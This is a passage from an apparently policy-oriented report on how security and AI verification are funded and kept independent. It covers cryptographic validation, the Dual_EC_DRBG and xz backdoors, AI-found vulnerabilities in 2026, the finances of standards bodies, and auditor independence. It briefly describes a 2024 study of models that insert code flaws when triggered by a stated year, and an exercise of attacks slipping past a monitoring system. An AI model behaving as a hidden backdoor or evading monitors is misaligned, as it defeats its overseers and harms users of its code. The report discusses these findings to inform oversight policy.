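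The vendor picks a laboratory from an accredited list and pays it to test the module against the FIPS 140 standard. The laboratory sends its report to the programme, whose reviewers ask questions before issuing a certificate. The certificate and a description of the module go on a public website that any buyer can search for free, but the test report stays confidential. The government's fee for a full validation has been about $10,000, depending on the security level, and the laboratory usually charges several times as much. In the early 2020s, vendors commonly waited more than a year for a certificate after the laboratory had filed its report, and some waited about two.

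OpenSSL's first validation shows how hard the process can be for a small project. It started in 2003 with official funding that ran out after six months, and in 2006 the government still wanted changes to the code. But once OpenSSL had its certificate, many vendors could build on the validated module.

Buyers can easily read too much into a certificate. OpenSSL's validated module contained its cryptographic functions but not the code that manages connections, which is where the Heartbleed bug was. Validation can also miss flaws in the parts it covers. In 2017, researchers led by Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that Infineon chips had been generating weak keys for years, even though products with those chips held FIPS 140 certificates.

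The certificate also covers only one version. If a vendor repairs a flaw, the repaired module may have to go through the programme again, and in the meantime an agency has to choose between validated code with a known flaw and repaired code without a certificate. NIST has shortened some update procedures, but a queue of a year or more is too slow for software that changes every few weeks.

### Two failures of trust

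In 2006 NIST published a standard for generating random numbers, which cryptography needs for its keys. One of its four methods, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. This method used two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q, and the standard did not explain how they were chosen.

The generator keeps a secret number s. To produce output, it multiplies Q by s and releases the x-coordinate of the resulting point, minus 16 bits. To update itself, it multiplies P by s and uses that x-coordinate as its next secret number. Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. Then

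sP = d(sQ)

That person can see almost all of sQ's x-coordinate in the output. They try the 65,536 possible values of the missing bits, multiply each candidate point by d, and keep the one that correctly predicts the next output. They then know everything the generator will produce.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in August 2007. Nobody could prove that the NSA knew d, and NIST left Dual_EC_DRBG in the standard. In September 2013, newspapers reported, based on Snowden's documents, that the NSA had worked to weaken the standard, and NIST advised people to stop using the method. That December, Reuters reported that the security company RSA had made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its products under a $10 million NSA contract. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

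Outside reviewers found the problem about a year after publication, but the body in charge of the standard deferred to an agency with an interest in the outcome, and no one outside could overrule it. Laboratory testing didn't help much either. OpenSSL had added Dual_EC_DRBG to its validated module at a sponsor's request, and the code passed the official tests despite a bug, discovered later, that made the generator unusable.

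The xz backdoor involved a different weakness. xz is a small data-compression program included in most versions of the Linux operating system, and one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent in useful improvements. Other accounts, probably run by the same people, complained that Collin was too slow, and he gradually gave Jia Tan control over releases. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a hidden way into servers that used it. Part of the malicious code was in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the release package but not in the public code repository, so even a careful reader of the repository would have missed it.

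Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor in March 2024 because logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than it should have. The backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems but hardly any machines in everyday use. Freund could trace the delay to its cause because the code was open, but openness did not ensure that anyone had looked before then. A one-off audit funded in 2020 would have come too early to find the backdoor.

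### The flood of AI-found vulnerabilities in 2026

In 2026 AI made flaws easy to find, and there are now too few people to deal with them. OpenSSL used to receive about nine reports and enquiries a month and now receives as many as 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. Of just over 400 reports in twelve months, 43 led to a published vulnerability. Someone still had to read the rest, and it is often harder to establish that an attacker cannot exploit a reported problem than to confirm that they can.

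Many of the early AI-generated bug reports were worthless. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* reported that curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended its paid rewards for bug reports in January, and that Google stopped taking submissions to its open-source reward programme on 1 October. The reports improved from the spring, but researchers working separately with the same AI tools kept sending duplicate reports to Linux's private security mailing list. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Anthropic's public dashboard at one point showed 1,596 vulnerabilities reported to 281 projects and 97 patched, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*.

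PHP, a programming language behind perhaps 70 per cent of websites, had an emergency similar to Heartbleed this year. In October its maintainers rushed out repairs for two serious flaws, one of which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to expose. The PHP Foundation had one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, its director said in The Straits Times' *PHP Foundation ‘under-funded’ with only 1 full-time staff member, director says*. More review alone would not have prevented the emergency, because the team had known of the underlying problem since 2024 but hadn't seen it as urgent and couldn't agree on a repair, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*. Nearly three-quarters of PHP installations were also running versions that no longer received support. In November US officials and lawmakers attributed several large outages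 mainly to the rush to patch AI-discovered flaws, Starks (2026) reported in *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*.

In March, Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave $12.5 million through Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, warned in the announcement that grants alone would not solve the problem. In April, Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using its Mythos Preview model and $4 million in cash. Of the cash, $2.5 million went to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, according to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*. The $1.5 million was a large sum for Apache, whose 2024 income was $2.4 million, compared with the Linux Foundation's $292 million (Zorz, 2026, *AI is adding to the review load on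 open-source projects*). In August, Anthropic added $35 million, again in credits, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Projects can use credits to find flaws and draft repairs, but not to pay the people who decide whether a repair is safe.

Some of the new effort goes into sorting reports before maintainers see them. In a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft, staff reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). The Linux Foundation's Akrites project, announced in June, plans a shared team to help maintainers respond.

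Other schemes serve their members first. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat committed $5 billion to Lightwell, which repairs open-source packages for business customers. Athena, a coalition led by the security company Chainguard, gives its members repaired versions before it discloses the flaws to everyone else. There are good reasons to keep a flaw private until a repair exists, but members are also paying for early access, which makes these schemes club goods. They have attracted far more money than the maintainers' own organisations. Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, doubted that even the autumn's attacks would change this, worrying that people "will just not care enough to actually do anything about it" (quoted in Slashdot, *Will AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Lead to Better Funding for Critical Open Source Projects?*, 2026).

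### How far the analogy reaches AI models

Cryptographic review works as well as it does partly because of four conditions that have little to do with money. AI models meet some of them. Which ones a model meets depends partly on whether it is open-weight (anyone can download and run it) or closed (customers can only reach it through the developer's servers).

| Condition | Open-weight model | Closed model |
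|---|---|---|
| Open code | Partly | No |
| A fixed object | Yes, for any one file | Only if the developer guarantees it |
| A precise definition of a break | For narrow claims only | For narrow claims only |
| Volunteers who earn a reputation | Yes, within their computing budget | Mostly with the developer's permission |

Reviewers can run an open-weight model without limits, look at its internal workings and retrain it to see what it might do if misused. But they can't read its weights the way they can read OpenSSL's code to find the line with a missing check, because the weights are billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Developers also often keep the training data private. The xz case was similar in that the code people could inspect differed from the code they were running. A distributor can guard against that by rebuilding xz from its public source, but hardly anyone could afford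 to retrain a large model to confirm where its weights came from. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere showed in 2024 that a model could learn to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and insert flaws when told it was 2024, and that standard safety training didn't remove this behavior.

The methods used to review and fund open-source cryptography carry over almost unchanged to the ordinary software around a model. For example, Alpha-Omega paid the security firm X41 D-Sec to audit vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models, and OSTIF helped arrange the audit.

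A downloaded file of weights does not change, so a finding about it remains true and anyone can confirm that they have the same file. However, users often retrain such models, and a finding may not hold for the altered copy. The developer of a closed model can change the weights, the hidden instructions or the safeguards at any time. A hospital could not then tell whether an evaluator had tested the version it uses. The module validation programme solves this by tying each certificate to a version, but most AI models would leave the market before a year-long wait for validation ended.

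Neither kind of model has a good definition of a break. When Beullens claimed to have broken Rainbow, anyone could run his program and see whether it produced the key. No such test exists for whether a model is safe for a hospital to use. Narrower claims are easier to test. METR and Redwood's exercise against OpenAI's monitoring system had an outcome both sides could recognise, because an attack either gets past a monitor or it doesn't. Developers could publish more of their safety claims in a form that others could refute. That would still leave out harms nobody has thought to define, and a claim can survive many attempts to refute it before it fails, as SIKE's did for eleven years.

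Volunteers already attack open-weight models for much the same reasons that cryptographers attack each other's designs. Marquess, in a post that Zeus News linked to, said the OpenSSL developers were motivated by pride in craftsmanship and a sense of responsibility. A student can publish a way around a model's safeguards within days of its release, but few can afford the extensive retraining that a worst-case test requires. The timing is worse than in NIST's competition, where the attacks came before anyone depended on the designs. Attacks on open-weight models come after release, when nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Volunteers who test closed models face the same limits on access and publication as METR and Apollo.

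People also gain much more reputation from finding a flaw than from repairing one or from reporting, after months of work, that they found nothing. Maintainers were overloaded in 2026 because finding flaws had become easy while the rest of the work had not. AI verification will need paid staff for this less rewarded work, but it starts from a better position than OpenSSL did, since METR's donors pledged about 25 times OSTIF's 2025 budget in six months.

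Of the four arrangements, the brokered audit seems the easiest to apply to closed models, because it doesn't need open code or a universal definition of safety. It does need a sponsor, an intermediary that picks the auditor, and a developer willing to open its systems and let the auditor publish. OSTIF has had an easier task because it works with maintainers who already publish their code and mostly want the help. An intermediary for AI would need the same cooperation from companies that could lose a lot from a bad report.

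## How standards organisations pay for themselves

Anyone who hires an auditor for an AI model must also specify the criteria to check it against. Standards organisations write these criteria, and many have funded themselves for decades. A standard is a document that sets out agreed requirements, methods or terms, such as how to measure the lead in paint. A committee drafts it, the organisation invites public comments, members vote, and the committee revises the text every few years. According to its *Building the future together*, the British Standards Institution (BSI), the UK's national standards body, has 1,564 committees and published 2,813 standards in 2025.

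A committee writing a standard for the hospital's note-taking tool would have to agree on how many notes to compare with recordings, which omissions count as serious, and how many serious omissions to allow. Vendors, doctors and insurers would want different answers, so much of the work of writing the standard would be negotiation, while checking a tool against it would mostly be measurement.

A committee writes a standard once, and any number of vendors can use it. The standard is a public good if it is free and a club good if the organisation sells it. A tester has to start again with each tool, but the vendor that wants to show its tool passed is an obvious customer. Testing is therefore easier to sell than writing standards, and some standards organisations rely on it for their income.

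### What the accounts show

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of 172 national bodies, including BSI. ISO's *Shaping the future through standards* contains its accounts for 2024. ASTM, an American organisation, writes standards for materials and products such as steel, fuel and concrete. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes standards for web pages, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the rules by which computers exchange data over the internet. The W3C figures come from its 2024 tax filing, as reproduced on the website Siviq, and the IETF figures come from its unaudited *Statement of Activity*.

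| Organisation | Period | Income | Main sources | Free to read? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO | 2024 | CHF 49.9 million | Members' fees 45%; sales and royalties 44% | Mostly not |
| ASTM | 2024 | $124.6 million | Publications 66%; laboratory services 23% | Mostly not |
| BSI | 2025 | £748.9 million | Certification, testing, audits and training 80%; division that writes and sells standards 11% | Mostly not |
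| W3C | 2024 | $8.7 million | Programme revenue, mainly dues, 93% | Yes |
| IETF | January to November 2025 | $18.1 million | Internet Society 47%; meetings 30%; investments 20% | Yes |

ISO probably depends on selling documents more than its accounts suggest, because the national bodies that pay its fees often earn part of their own income from selling standards. ASTM openly depends on sales. Its 27,610 members paid $2.7 million in fees, or about $100 each, so joining costs little and readers pay for nearly everything. Some buyers of standards are public bodies. For example, the UK's National Nuclear Laboratory (UKNNL) bought a three-year subscription to BSI's standards, according to UKNNL's contract notice *British Standards Institute (BSI)* (2025).

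BSI earns far more from checking compliance with standards than from writing them. It has no shareholders and puts its profits into its work, including the national standards it writes under an agreement with the government. This subsidy is useful, but it gives BSI a financial reason to favour standards that companies can be certified against, because certification brings in fees every year. A standard that only explains a test method brings in just the price of a download.

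W3C's standards are free because about 335 member organisations pay dues, as W3C's *Who we are* explains. The dues vary with a member's size and country, and examples from April 2026 in W3C's *Membership Fees* range from $1,905 a year for a small Indian company to €59,500 for a large French one. The European telecoms body ETSI also gives its standards away, and says members' contributions make up 71.9 per cent of its income. Dues work well when companies need their products to be compatible, since websites would break in a browser that ignored W3C's standards. An AI developer gains less from a shared safety test, particularly one it might fail.

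The IETF has no members and charges no dues. Its largest funder is the Internet Society, a nonprofit that gets most of its money from the registry for .org web addresses, so millions of website owners each indirectly pay a little. The IETF also charges people to attend its meetings and finds sponsors for them, but the meetings don't reliably make money. For 2026, it has budgeted $4.6 million in meeting income and $5.6 million in meeting costs (IETF, 2026).

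An endowment is meant to cover shortfalls like this. IETF's *2024 Audited Financials* put its net assets at $32.0 million, somewhat more than two years' spending. Investments brought in $3.7 million in the first eleven months of 2025, when the IETF had budgeted for $0.4 million. A bad year in the markets could leave investment income equally far below budget.

Taxpayers fund NIST, which ran the cryptographic competitions. Congress gave it about $1.46 billion for 2024, most of it for laboratory research and only a small part for standards. This funding lets NIST publish its work free without having to please buyers, but its budget depends on Congress, which cut it by about a tenth for 2024.

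### UL and the fire insurers

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) was first funded by insurers, who would have to pay if a product failed. In 1893, insurers who were worried about the electric wiring at the Chicago World's Fair sent an engineer, William Henry Merrill, to inspect it. The next year, local fire underwriters paid for him to open a small laboratory to test electrical products. UL published its first standard, for fire doors, in 1903. Manufacturers' testing fees gradually replaced the insurers' subsidy.

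For more than a century UL, a nonprofit, both wrote standards and sold tests. In 2012 it moved its testing business into a for-profit subsidiary, now called UL Solutions. A separate nonprofit, UL Standards & Engagement, writes the standards. When UL Solutions listed on the stock exchange in April 2024, that nonprofit received around $950 million from selling shares and kept control of the company. UL Solutions had revenue of $3.05 billion in 2025, according to BriefGlance's *UL Solutions Tops $3B Revenue, Pivots for AI & Energy Future*.

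The split gives the standards writers a large endowment, so they don't have to sell documents or collect dues. But much of that endowment is shares in a company that earns more when more products need testing, so standards writing and testing are less separate than the two names suggest.

Insurers could fund UL because fires were frequent and an investigator could often trace one to a particular wire or lamp. Serious AI failures are rarer so far and harder to trace, and insurers have little claims history for estimating what a standard would save them. The closest parallel in AI to the insurers that funded UL is the AI Underwriting Company, the insurer among AVERI's donors.

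### Two lawsuits over the right to read a standard

Selling standards causes little trouble while they are voluntary. But governments often write them into law, and people then have to buy the standard to find out what the law requires. Public.Resource.Org, a Californian nonprofit that puts legal texts online, has fought this in Europe and the United States.

In Europe the dispute concerned harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests from the European standards bodies to fill in the technical detail of EU law. A product that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. In 2018 Public.Resource.Org and an Irish nonprofit, Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on chemicals in toys and one on the release of nickel. The Commission refused, saying that disclosure would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests,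 and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021.

The Court of Justice overturned that judgment on 5 March 2024. It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, even though private bodies write them and manufacturers may in principle show compliance some other way. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure because citizens must be able to read the law that applies to them. The court did not decide whether the standards are still under copyright, so someone who obtains a copy from the Commission may still not be free to republish it.

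The ruling affects ISO's income because many European standards reproduce ISO texts. In late 2024 ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical standards, sued the European Commission over the release of standards that contain their material.

The American case started in 2013, when ASTM and two other organisations sued the nonprofit Public.Resource.Org for posting hundreds of their standards online. Regulators had "incorporated by reference" most of these standards, meaning that regulations required people to follow them but did not reprint them. On 12 September 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled in *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* that posting incorporated standards for non-commercial use is fair use, an exception to copyright. The court reasoned that the nonprofit was informing the public about the law and had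 copied only what the law required people to follow. ASTM and the others argued that free copies would ruin their sales, but they could not show much of a loss even though the copies had been online for years.

The D.C. Circuit also didn't invalidate the copyright itself, so its ruling doesn't plainly cover a company that posts standards for profit. UpCodes, a startup that sells tools for searching building codes, is testing that point in court. In October 2024 a federal judge in Pennsylvania refused to order UpCodes to take down ASTM's standards while the case continued, and ASTM appealed. Standards organisations have also lobbied for the Pro Codes Act, which would let them keep their copyright in incorporated standards if they put a free version online. In July 2024 a majority of the House of Representatives voted for the bill, but it fell short of the two-thirds required under the fast-track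 procedure its supporters had chosen.

ASTM's publication sales rose from $77.0 million in 2023 to $81.7 million in 2024, the first full year after the ruling. Its spending on "legal, copyright and strategy" rose from $0.4 million to $1.6 million. One year is weak evidence of the ruling's effect, and sales might have risen faster without it. Any loss might stay small, because regulations often name an old edition while engineers want the current one, and because more than half of ASTM's standards sales come from outside the US (Kireta, 2026, *Building Global Relevance*).

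The two rulings suggest that selling documents would be a poor way to fund AI safety standards. A safety standard would matter most once a law referred to it, which is also when the public would have the strongest claim to read it for free.

### The cost that the accounts leave out

None of these accounts includes the largest contribution, the time of the people who write the standards. BSI describes its 12,643 committee members as volunteers, though most receive a salary from an employer. If each gave ten days a year, valued at £500 a day (both figures are guesses), their work would be worth about £63 million a year, nearly three-quarters of the revenue of the BSI division that develops and sells standards.

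Employers donate this time partly because it gives them influence over the text. A committee may work on a standard for three years, and people who attend every meeting, offer to write the first draft and answer comments have more say than those who send one letter. A large developer can assign someone to do this work, but the hospital would have to take a doctor or an engineer off other work, and the note-taking vendor might have nobody to send. Low fees do little to help smaller organisations take part, because the salary of the person attending is much larger than W3C's lowest dues.

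The best-known count of an AI committee's members is by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. In January 2025 it examined Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which writes the harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act. Of the 143 members it identified, 55 per cent came from companies or consultancies and 9 per cent from civil society. The group had an interest in finding this, and a count of seats doesn't measure influence. Companies also employ many of the people who understand the systems, but it is awkward to rely mainly on those employees to write standards that limit what their employers may do.

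A few subsidies exist. The EU funds four organisations to represent consumers, workers, environmental groups and small firms in European standards work. These organisations can comment on drafts, but the national delegations vote on them. The EU also funds StandICT, which gives grants to individual European experts, some of whom work on AI. ISO spent CHF 2.7 million on capacity building in 2024, about 5 per cent of its total spending.

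The sums are smaller elsewhere. The IETF lets anyone join its mailing lists and gave free registration to 16 per cent of in-person attendees at one of its 2025 meetings. It also budgeted $70,000 that year for outreach and diversity programmes but had spent none of it by the end of November. W3C (2024) announced a $660,037 grant from the Ford Foundation for its work on making websites usable by people with disabilities. The grant pays staff to do the work, which probably helps disabled users more than paying for another committee seat would.

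### Who writes the AI standards

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, the first international standard for AI management systems, in December 2023. An organisation that follows it must set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, and keep records. The standard doesn't set a test that a model must pass. A hospital that sees a vendor's certificate learns that the vendor has a process for managing risk, but little about whether the tool omits a drug dose.

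As is usual for ISO, employers pay the experts, national bodies pay fees to ISO, and readers pay roughly CHF 200 for a copy of the standard. Much of the money comes later, from certification. BSI was the first body that the UK's national accreditor approved to certify against the standard, according to *The British Standards Institution 2025 Annual Report and Accounts*. BSI also sells courses on the standard. In 2025, growing demand for AI assessment and certification helped to offset a slowdown in its medical device work.

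The European standards are late. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies behind JTC 21, to write standards by April 2025 that would support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. ISO/IEC 42001 could not simply fill the gap, because it is built around an organisation's own objectives, while the Act protects people's health, safety and rights. The first draft, on quality management, did not go out for public comment until October 2025. That month CEN and CENELEC also decided to have small groups finish the most delayed drafts and to let committees skip a final vote. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, partly because of the delay.

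The committee needed more expert time and agreement between members with opposed interests, and more money for secretaries and meeting rooms would not have provided either. Small drafting groups save time by leaving people out, most easily those who could hardly afford to attend. Employers, national bodies and EU grants share the costs of this work. Once the Commission formally adopts the standards as harmonised, the 2024 judgment should apply to them, and the national bodies will find it harder to recover their share by selling them.

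NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is free. In 2025 NIST started a pilot that separates drafting a standard from negotiating it. For these "zero drafts", its staff collect comments from anyone, write a first version and hand it to a private standards body to finish. One of the first topics was how to test and evaluate AI systems. Taxpayers fund the most laborious stage, and a small organisation can comment without keeping someone on a committee for years. However, developers can still rewrite the text later in the private committee.

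NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government, added an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. NIST has also chosen ASTM to lead a new centre that supports standards work on emerging technologies. ASTM gets most of its income from selling documents, so whether the results of this publicly funded work will be free depends on the terms NIST sets.

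None of these texts covers the working conditions of evaluators, such as how much time and access a developer must give them. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that includes METR and Transluce, wrote AEF-1 to cover them. The forum did not have to negotiate among dozens of countries, which helps to explain why AEF-1 was finished before the European standards. Several of the forum's members are nonprofits, so their donors pay for much of the drafting. The evaluators also stand to gain from the standard, since more time and access would make their work easier and their findings more valuable. But a developer can ignore a voluntary standard that it had no part in writing, as OpenAI did when it set SecureBio's testing time.

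AVERI plans further standards on access, audit governance and conflicts of interest, and wants to help the forum expand. It has offered these as projects to research fellows, according to MATS's *Patricia Paskov & Miles Brundage (AVERI)*. MATS is a training programme that pairs new researchers with mentors and pays the researchers a stipend, so here too people AVERI doesn't pay do some of the drafting, and AVERI's donors fund the rest.

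Demand for AI standards grew quickly in the autumn of 2026. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reported that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators had signed a letter in favour of standards for independent evaluators. It also reported that Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, had called on governments and companies such as Anthropic and Google to set up standards committees. The companies could easily staff these committees, and METR's donors could probably pay for an evaluator to attend, but hospitals and small vendors would need outside funding to keep a representative there until the final vote.

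## Independence when the checked company pays

A good standard is of little use to the hospital if the evaluator applying it has a reason to be lenient. Most evaluators call themselves independent, but that can refer to who pays them, who chooses them, who controls what they publish, or whose jobs and friendships depend on the outcome. An evaluator can be independent in one of these respects but not in another.

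| Arrangement | Who pays the evaluator | Who chooses it | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | METR's donors | OpenAI, by granting access | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| METR's work inside Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic | METR, with limited redactions |
| OSTIF audit of open-source code | A sponsor, through OSTIF | OSTIF | OSTIF |
| Cryptographic module test | The vendor | The vendor, from an accredited list | The government publishes the certificate but not the report |

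Control over publication matters even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a serious flaw and that any competent evaluator has a 70 per cent chance of finding it. A developer that commissions one evaluation has a 30 per cent chance of getting a clean report. If it commissions three confidential evaluations, and the evaluators' misses are independent, its chance of getting at least one clean report rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. The developer can then publish that report and keep the others private. Without anyone lying, a hospital considering the model would see a clean report and not know about the others. Requiring developers to disclose every evaluation they commission would remove this advantage without changing who pays.

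Careers are harder to regulate. Developers pay well for the skills that evaluators have, so an evaluator may be examining a future employer. An evaluator who spends months inside a company may also make friends there.

### The factories of Gujarat

The best evidence on how an auditor's terms of engagement affect its reports comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The study took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where a 1996 court order required heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visit each factory in three seasons of the year, measure pollutants in its air and wastewater, and send a report to the factory and the state's pollution board.

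The formal rules required auditors to have technical qualifications, limited them to three years in a row at the same factory, and allowed them to lose their certification over an inaccurate report. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

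The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers left 240 plants under the old system. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of the other 233 and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. In the second year the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose figures best matched the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

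Near the end, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the old system and found widespread false reporting. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, auditors had reported 93 per cent of plants as within the legal limit, but 59 per cent of the re-checks were over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the re-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant.

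The new terms cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the drop, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who believe auditors cannot stay impartial once deeply involved with a client. But in Gujarat, at least, the same audit firms reported much more truthfully under the new terms.

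Factories under the new terms also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the authors' own research network, puts the fall at 28 per cent. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the pollution board kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The 0.21 estimate also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11.

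The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because every plant under the new terms got the whole package and the sample was too small to test each part separately. The parts also depend on one another. A plant can still shop for a lenient auditor if the fee is fixed but auditors aren't randomly assigned, and it can pay a randomly assigned auditor on the side if no one re-checks the audits. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. But this compares one year with the next, so something else may have changed at the same time.

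More frequent inspections alone did much less. In a 2013 report to one of the study's funders, the same team gave preliminary results from a related trial that doubled government inspections from about two to four a year. The inspectors cited more plants for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. The team attributes this to an inspection still being several steps away from a penalty.

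Gujarat adopted only part of the package. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the state began assigning auditors at random and fixing their fees in 2015, but by 2019 the board still had not introduced on-site re-checks, and its officials were reviewing the reports themselves. J-PAL adds that software now assigns the auditors, so officials cannot pick favourites. Factories still pay for their audits but no longer choose the auditor. Nobody has tested this version, which lacks the re-checks that would expose an auditor who takes a bribe.

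Gujarat's auditors sold made-up numbers, and nothing suggests that METR or Apollo does anything similar. The experiment is more relevant to the routine certificates that vendors may soon buy in large numbers. A hospital could look for the same warning sign, a fee too low to cover the tests the certificate describes.

Re-checks would work for some AI tests but not others. A second evaluator with the same access could rerun a test on the same version of a model and compare scores. It would be harder to confirm that a model has no hidden tendency to deceive, because both evaluators could miss it. Random assignment is also harder with a handful of developers and a few dozen specialised evaluators, since a draw might send biologists to examine a company's monitoring software. A scheme could draw evaluators within each specialty, or let a developer choose its main evaluator and draw only the re-checker.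 Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, which probably applies to AI developers too.

### When bond issuers began to pay

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) originally charged investors for their ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds instead, and S&P followed in July 1974. A common explanation for the change is that photocopiers let investors share the agencies' manuals without paying, much as vendors could share a subscription to AI test results.

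Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used the four-year gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P switched to charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds that created a greater conflict of interest because they were likely to bring higher fees or had lower credit quality. According to a 2011 summary of the paper, the average rise was about a fifth of a rating category. This saved the issuer roughly a tenth of a percentage point in interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974.

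Ratings can rise without getting worse. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies charging issuers became relatively better at predicting defaults, and interprets the higher ratings as a sign that ratings became more informative, possibly because a company shares more with an agency it has hired. AI developers might also share more with an evaluator they pay, although METR has the best access at Anthropic without taking a fee.

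The bond study shows that changing who pays can modestly shift expert judgements, but it leaves some doubt about whether those judgements became less accurate. It compares bonds that both agencies rated, so it cannot show what happens when an issuer drops the stricter agency. That case is more worrying for AI, because a developer can refuse access to an evaluator it dislikes.

Charging the users also creates conflicts of interest. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors must hold more capital against poorly rated bonds, so they gain when a high-yielding bond gets a good rating. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that raters lean towards the positions of the investors who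 pay them, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors. A software vendor that has built its product on a model has a similar conflict. It wants to know about the model's flaws, but it also wants the model to be certified, especially if certification protects the vendor in court.

### Licensed competition

Several proposals would have governments license private verifiers, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), and let them compete for developers' business. The government would set safety outcomes and could revoke the licence of an IVO that failed to secure them. Developers that volunteered for verification would get some protection from lawsuits. Freedman of Fathom is a leading supporter, and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a similar system in 2023.

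Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, believes such a market would repeat the failure of the credit raters before the 2008 financial crisis. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, he recounts how banks bundled loans and paid agencies to rate the bundles. If an analyst refused to give the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. An agency lost market share immediately if it declined the work, while the penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and never threatened the agencies' survival. The agencies also had government approval. After the crisis, Moody's employees testified that the company had put revenue and market share first once it went public.

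Scholl expects IVOs to do the minimum their licences require and compete on speed and price. He doubts that customers would stop them. Someone buying a building wants strict fire rules because their own building might burn, but much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on people who never bought it.

The threat of a ruined reputation might deter verifiers from being lenient. The standard example is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed in late 2001 after hiding large debts, Andersen's clients left, and within a year the firm had stopped auditing public companies. Fear of this outcome had not kept Andersen honest, though it might have made other firms more careful. Scholl argues that governments have since avoided destroying another large accounting firm because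 so few are left, and notes that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of only $745,000. Governments could be just as reluctant to destroy an AI verifier if only two or three could examine the largest models.

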